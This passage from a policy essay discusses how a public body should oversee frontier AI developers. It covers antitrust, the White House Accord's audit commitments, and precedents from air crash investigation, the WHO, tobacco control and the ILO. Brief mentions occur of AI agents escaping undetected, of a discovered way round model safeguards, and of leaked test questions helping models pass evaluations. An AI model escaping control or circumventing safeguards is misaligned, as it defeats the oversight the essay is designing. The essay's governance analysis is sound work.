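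Both positions make sense if they refer to different activities. Warning a competitor about a jailbreak hardly reduces competition, and in 2014 the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to concern them. But an agreement to delay new models directly limits what customers can buy. A government promise not to prosecute would not stop private lawsuits like this one, so companies that wanted to agree on a common pace would need an antitrust exemption from Congress. In 2015 Congress passed a similar exemption, with an expiry date, for sharing cyber-threat information.

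A slowdown by American companies alone also looks different from abroad. Amodei wrote in his essay that he wanted to widen the American lead over China. China Daily called the proposed framework a club that had written its rules before announcing its guests, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four commitments for each company:

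- Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure that they do not break into other systems.
- Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work.
- Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them too.
- Appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the findings and see that problems are fixed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but do not belong to the FMF. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

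On 3 December the companies accepted deadlines, as Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. By 31 December 2026 each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards in place, and should aim for its board committee to have met to review compliance.

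These dates make the promises easier to check, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or testing method. Two auditors could therefore approve very different safeguards. Each company will also choose its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before Duflo and colleagues' experiment.

### Who checks what companies say

| Arrangement | What it does | Is there an outside check? |
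|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members exchange warnings and safety methods | No |
| Seoul and Chinese commitments | Companies make public promises | None built into the promises |
| Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Would set standards and certify auditors | Possibly, once it exists |
| White House Accord | Companies introduce internal controls | Yes, by an auditor the company hires |
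| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government experts test models before release | Yes, if the developer gives access |

The government center is the only public body in the table. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let it test their new models for risks to cybersecurity and national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). So xAI, which does not belong to the FMF, has accepted closer outside examination than the FMF requires of its members.

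Industry support for further principles has added no checks. On 4 December King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which would make developers and deployers share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis was the principles' best-known industry supporter and that they are not meant to shape future regulation.

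People involved in planning the new standards authority told The Information that the center might lack the money and technical capacity to test the most advanced models. They have an interest in making their project look necessary, but if they are right, the government's tester would have to rely on companies for equipment and expertise as well as access.

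## On what terms should a public body work with AI companies?

The international body would likewise depend on AI companies for their models, records and expertise, and would then have to judge those same companies.

### Should companies judge their own risks?

Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, argues in The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* that companies profiting from AI should not be the only ones to assess its risks and decide how much risk society accepts. A company loses sales if it declares its own model unsafe, but other people bear most of the harm if it wrongly declares the model safe.

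Aviation shows the risk of relying on companies to assess their own products. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees approve much of the design of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led flight-control software to push their noses down repeatedly. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about that software.

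The usual argument for working with AI companies is that outsiders lack the knowledge and computing power to assess frontier models alone. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the people able to test these models increasingly work for private companies. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in also supports the argument, since it relied on OpenAI for both the records and the AI that helped to read them.

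Excluding industry may also skew the mix of experts who remain. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, complains that the WHO's cancer agency, IARC, keeps out anyone with industry ties but lets people linked to environmental campaigns and lawsuits dominate its working groups. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, adds that studies funded by governments and charities can be biased too. Both groups represent businesses that IARC's findings can hurt, but they are right that industry money is not the only source of bias. An AI body should also ask its experts about income from campaign groups and litigation.

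The reply justifies asking companies for facts and explanations, but not letting them decide whether a model is safe enough. Their engineers may know best how a model works, but that gives them no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept.

### Aviation: companies supply evidence

Air accident investigations already draw on manufacturers' expertise while leaving a public authority in charge. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2010), the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads and has full control of the investigation. The countries that designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative, assisted by advisers whom the manufacturer proposes. The investigation aims only to prevent further accidents, and courts deal with blame separately.

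The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives companies less influence over its conclusions. It has about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it invites companies to supply specialists as "parties" to an investigation. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the parties check the factual reports and may propose findings, which go on the public record. They take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report, and they cannot send lawyers.

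The NTSB can also discipline a company without losing access to its evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. That June a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation and speculated about the cause, which the company had agreed not to do. The NTSB announced in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) that Boeing would remain a party to the investigation but lose access to the information investigators were producing. The NTSB could still subpoena Boeing's records. An AI body that relied on voluntary access could not risk such a penalty, because the company might stop cooperating.

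Air crash investigation is the best precedent for investigating AI incidents, but it has two weaknesses as a model. Air crashes are hard to hide, whereas a developer may be the only one to know that its agents have escaped. Crash investigators also start work after an accident, while an AI body would have to judge some models before they had harmed anyone.

The evidence is also easier to lose. NTSB (2021) rules require American airlines to preserve the wreckage and all related records until the agency takes charge of them. An AI developer should likewise have to keep its logs and an exact copy of the model involved, because an updated model may no longer behave the same way.

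### The WHO: companies may speak but not decide

For everyday dealings with companies, an AI body could start from the World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016). Companies may attend the WHO's consultations and give it evidence, but may not help write its advice or take part in its decisions. The WHO does not accept staff on loan from companies or use company money to set standards. It refuses to deal with the tobacco and arms industries. In an emergency the Director-General may relax the procedures, but must tell member states and justify the decision.

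Under these rules, a non-profit that represents companies counts as part of the private sector. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which its member companies fund and govern, would therefore face the same restrictions as its members. It could apply for "official relations", a status that the WHO's Executive Board reviews every three years. If accepted, it could send a representative to the Assembly, who could speak with the chair's permission but not vote.

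The International Baby Food Action Network, a campaign group, objected that the framework put companies on an equal footing with other outside groups and gave them ways to exert undue influence, as Intellectual Property Watch (2016) reported. The ban on company money for standards addresses part of this criticism. But a large company can still afford to send specialists to every consultation, while a small charity may struggle to attend one.

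The bigger weakness of the WHO's rules as a model for AI is that they allow companies to share information but do not require it. This matters more for AI because outsiders can test an unreleased model only with the developer's help, whereas scientists can study a virus without a drug company's permission. An AI body would need both the WHO's limits on company influence and a legal right to evidence.

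### Tobacco: keep the industry away from policy

Governments treat tobacco companies much more harshly. Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco treaty requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which the treaty's parties adopted in 2008, describe the conflict between the industry and public health as "irreconcilable". Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and preferably in public. They should also refuse partnerships with the industry and keep its employees off committees that make health policy.

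Avoiding AI companies to this extent would be a mistake. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, and governments can regulate them without much help from the manufacturers. AI, by contrast, has large benefits, and its developers hold most of the evidence about its dangers. The companies' interests also partly match the public's, since a disaster could ruin the company that caused it.

Still, three of the tobacco rules would suit an AI body:

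- Governments should not accept a voluntary industry code as a substitute for enforceable law. This would apply to the White House Accord and to any standards that the companies' planned authority adopts.
- They should require companies to supply information and penalise them if it is false or misleading.
- They should treat state-owned companies like private ones. Otherwise a government could protect its own AI developer by calling it a public institution.

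### Labour: employers vote beside governments

The International Labour Organization (ILO) gives industry much more power. Under ILO's *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the yearly conference. All four vote separately, and a new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, employers have a quarter of the total, so they cannot block a convention alone. They can do so with the support of just over one in six government delegates:

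¼ + (⅙ × ½) = ⅓

Employers have a reason to accept rules they helped write, and the workers who negotiate with them know what happens in their factories. AI has no equally well-organised group to balance the companies. AI users have no unions, and most countries have no frontier developer to send as a delegate.

Voting is also a poor way to settle facts. Delegates can reasonably bargain over the length of a working week, but a developer's vote should not affect the finding on whether its model can help someone grow a virus. Even the ILO's supervision of existing rules can stall. In 2012 employers refused to agree on which countries' records an ILO committee should examine, because they rejected ILO experts' view that a convention protects the right to strike, so the committee examined no individual country's case that year.

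Huang's proposal in Völkerrechtsblog avoids some of these problems. Affected communities, developers and governments would have an equal voice on a purely advisory council. An AI body could also copy the ILO's complaints procedure, which lets associations of employers or workers report that a government is not applying a convention it has joined. Engineers' unions and organisations of people harmed by AI could have the same right.

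### Where an industry forum would fit

The body could give the FMF, or a similar forum, any of four roles.

| Role | What the forum could do | What would happen to a developer outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Vote on rules and budgets | Its competitors would vote on rules that it had to follow |
| Observer | Attend meetings and comment | It would be at a disadvantage unless the body invited it too |
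| Channel for reports | Collect members' reports and pass them on | It would have no route for its own reports and might receive warnings late |
| Kept at a distance | Send written comments, as anyone can | The body would treat it like every other developer |

Membership is the worst choice because it would let a few companies vote on their own supervision and would strengthen the charge that the leading laboratories are forming a cartel. Using the forum as a channel might be efficient, since its members already exchange warnings, but its staff could delay or soften a report, and other developers would feel pressure to join an organisation that their competitors control.

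Observer status is reasonable for general discussions of testing methods. IARC lets observers speak only when the chair invites them, and they may not draft text or contribute to the evaluation. An AI body could adopt the same rule and offer observer seats on equal terms to developers outside the forum. When it assessed a particular model or incident, it should deal directly with the company concerned, without involving the forum.

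A legal duty to report for every developer whose models passed a set capability threshold would remove most of the remaining advantage of belonging to the forum. Each developer would report directly to the body, on the same form and by the same deadline, and the body would send its warnings to all of them at once.

Suppose six of ten frontier developers belong to the forum, and one of the six discovers a way round its own safeguards that also works on the other nine companies' models. If it reports through the forum, the other five members hear first, and the four outsiders wait for the forum to inform the body and for the body to inform them. Under the direct duty, the company reports to the body, which tells all nine at the same time. Companies could still join the forum to compare safety methods, but membership would not bring them earlier warnings or better standing with their assessors.

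The duty would bind only developers in countries that had made it law. The body should still accept voluntary reports from other countries and send urgent warnings to them, since attackers can exploit a weakness in any country. It could withhold the most sensitive details from companies it could not punish for leaking them.

### Confidential information and publication

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with access to every leading laboratory's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They propose publishing ratings, sharing findings confidentially with the developer, and classifying details of dangerous capabilities. The body could reduce the risk further by testing models on the developer's secure computers where possible, so that it had fewer copies to guard. Its assessors would need a private area on those computers to prevent the developer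 from learning the test questions.

Companies that send confidential information to the NTSB must mark every page that contains it. An AI body could require the same, which would discourage companies from calling a whole report confidential. But the NTSB may show one party's confidential information to other parties in the same investigation. An AI body should not do this with training methods or model weights, because the other parties might be direct competitors.

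American accident investigation rules let a company object to publication without giving it a veto. The National Transportation Safety Board can publish a company's confidential business information if it needs the information to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or its conclusion about the cause. It must first give the company at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, describes a similar procedure between countries. Governments that took part in an investigation have 30 days to comment on the draft report, and investigators should append any comments they reject.

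The AI body could combine these rules by giving a developer 30 days to correct a full report and ten days' notice before any trade secret became public. It would publish the developer's objections beside the findings. It could issue urgent warnings without waiting for these periods to end, but would still withhold details that could help an attacker. The developer could not brief journalists on the draft or advertise a favourable result, just as companies may not use the WHO's work for commercial purposes.

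### Protection for honest reports

People may hide mistakes if what they say can be used to punish them. ICAO's rules therefore prevent investigators from releasing interviews and cockpit recordings for purposes other than the investigation, unless a judicial authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for American aviation since 1976. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though accidents and crimes do not qualify.

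For AI, the law could stop courts and regulators from using a promptly filed incident report, or an employee's interview, as evidence against whoever provided it. They could still obtain the original logs in the ordinary way, so a company could not protect damaging evidence by attaching it to a report. Victims could still sue. Companies that broke a rule deliberately, or filed a late or false report, would lose the protection.

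Fines also have to be set so that a company loses less by reporting a violation than by hiding it. In the earlier example of a $5 billion fine and a 20% chance of detection, a company that hid a violation would lose $1 billion on average. It would therefore have a financial reason to report itself only if the fine after a prompt report were well below $1 billion. Governments could still make the company switch off the model, because it would be just as dangerous whoever had reported it.

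### Competition law

Ramos asks whether American antitrust law might prevent leading AI companies from agreeing to slow down. A public body could avoid part of this problem by dealing with each company separately. Developers would report only to the body, which would remove prices, release dates and product plans before passing a warning to competitors. The WHO's framework also has a useful rule for technical advice. If the WHO helps one manufacturer meet WHO specifications for a product, it must offer the same opportunity to every company known to be interested.

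A limit on AI development should come from governments rather than from an agreement among companies. American law generally protects companies that jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would hurt their competitors. This protection did not cover the steel companies that packed a standards meeting in 1980, because the meeting was held by a private association. AI companies would have a better defence if they asked a public authority for a limit, but American courts might not protect them if that authority were an international organisation. National governments should therefore write the limit into their own laws.

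### Staff who change sides

An AI body would find it hard to follow the WHO's ban on borrowing company staff completely, because so few people can test frontier models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that companies lend engineers to build shared testing equipment. This exception is sensible if the loans are short and the engineers never see the confidential test questions, which they could use to help their employers' models pass. The engineers should also have no access to rival models and no part in writing findings.

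The rules on experts' shareholdings and past jobs should apply to permanent assessors too. A separate rule should cover the jobs assessors take after they leave, because an assessor who hopes to work for a company may judge it leniently. Under the tobacco guidelines, officials should tell their employer if they intend to join the industry within a set time after leaving. An AI body could go further and make assessors wait a year before joining any developer they had assessed.

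The testing body would have to pay departing specialists for part of that year, or few good candidates would apply. If a tenth of the 250 specialists in the earlier cost estimate left for such companies each year, paying them half their normal cost during the wait would add $5.5 million a year, about 2% of the body's budget.
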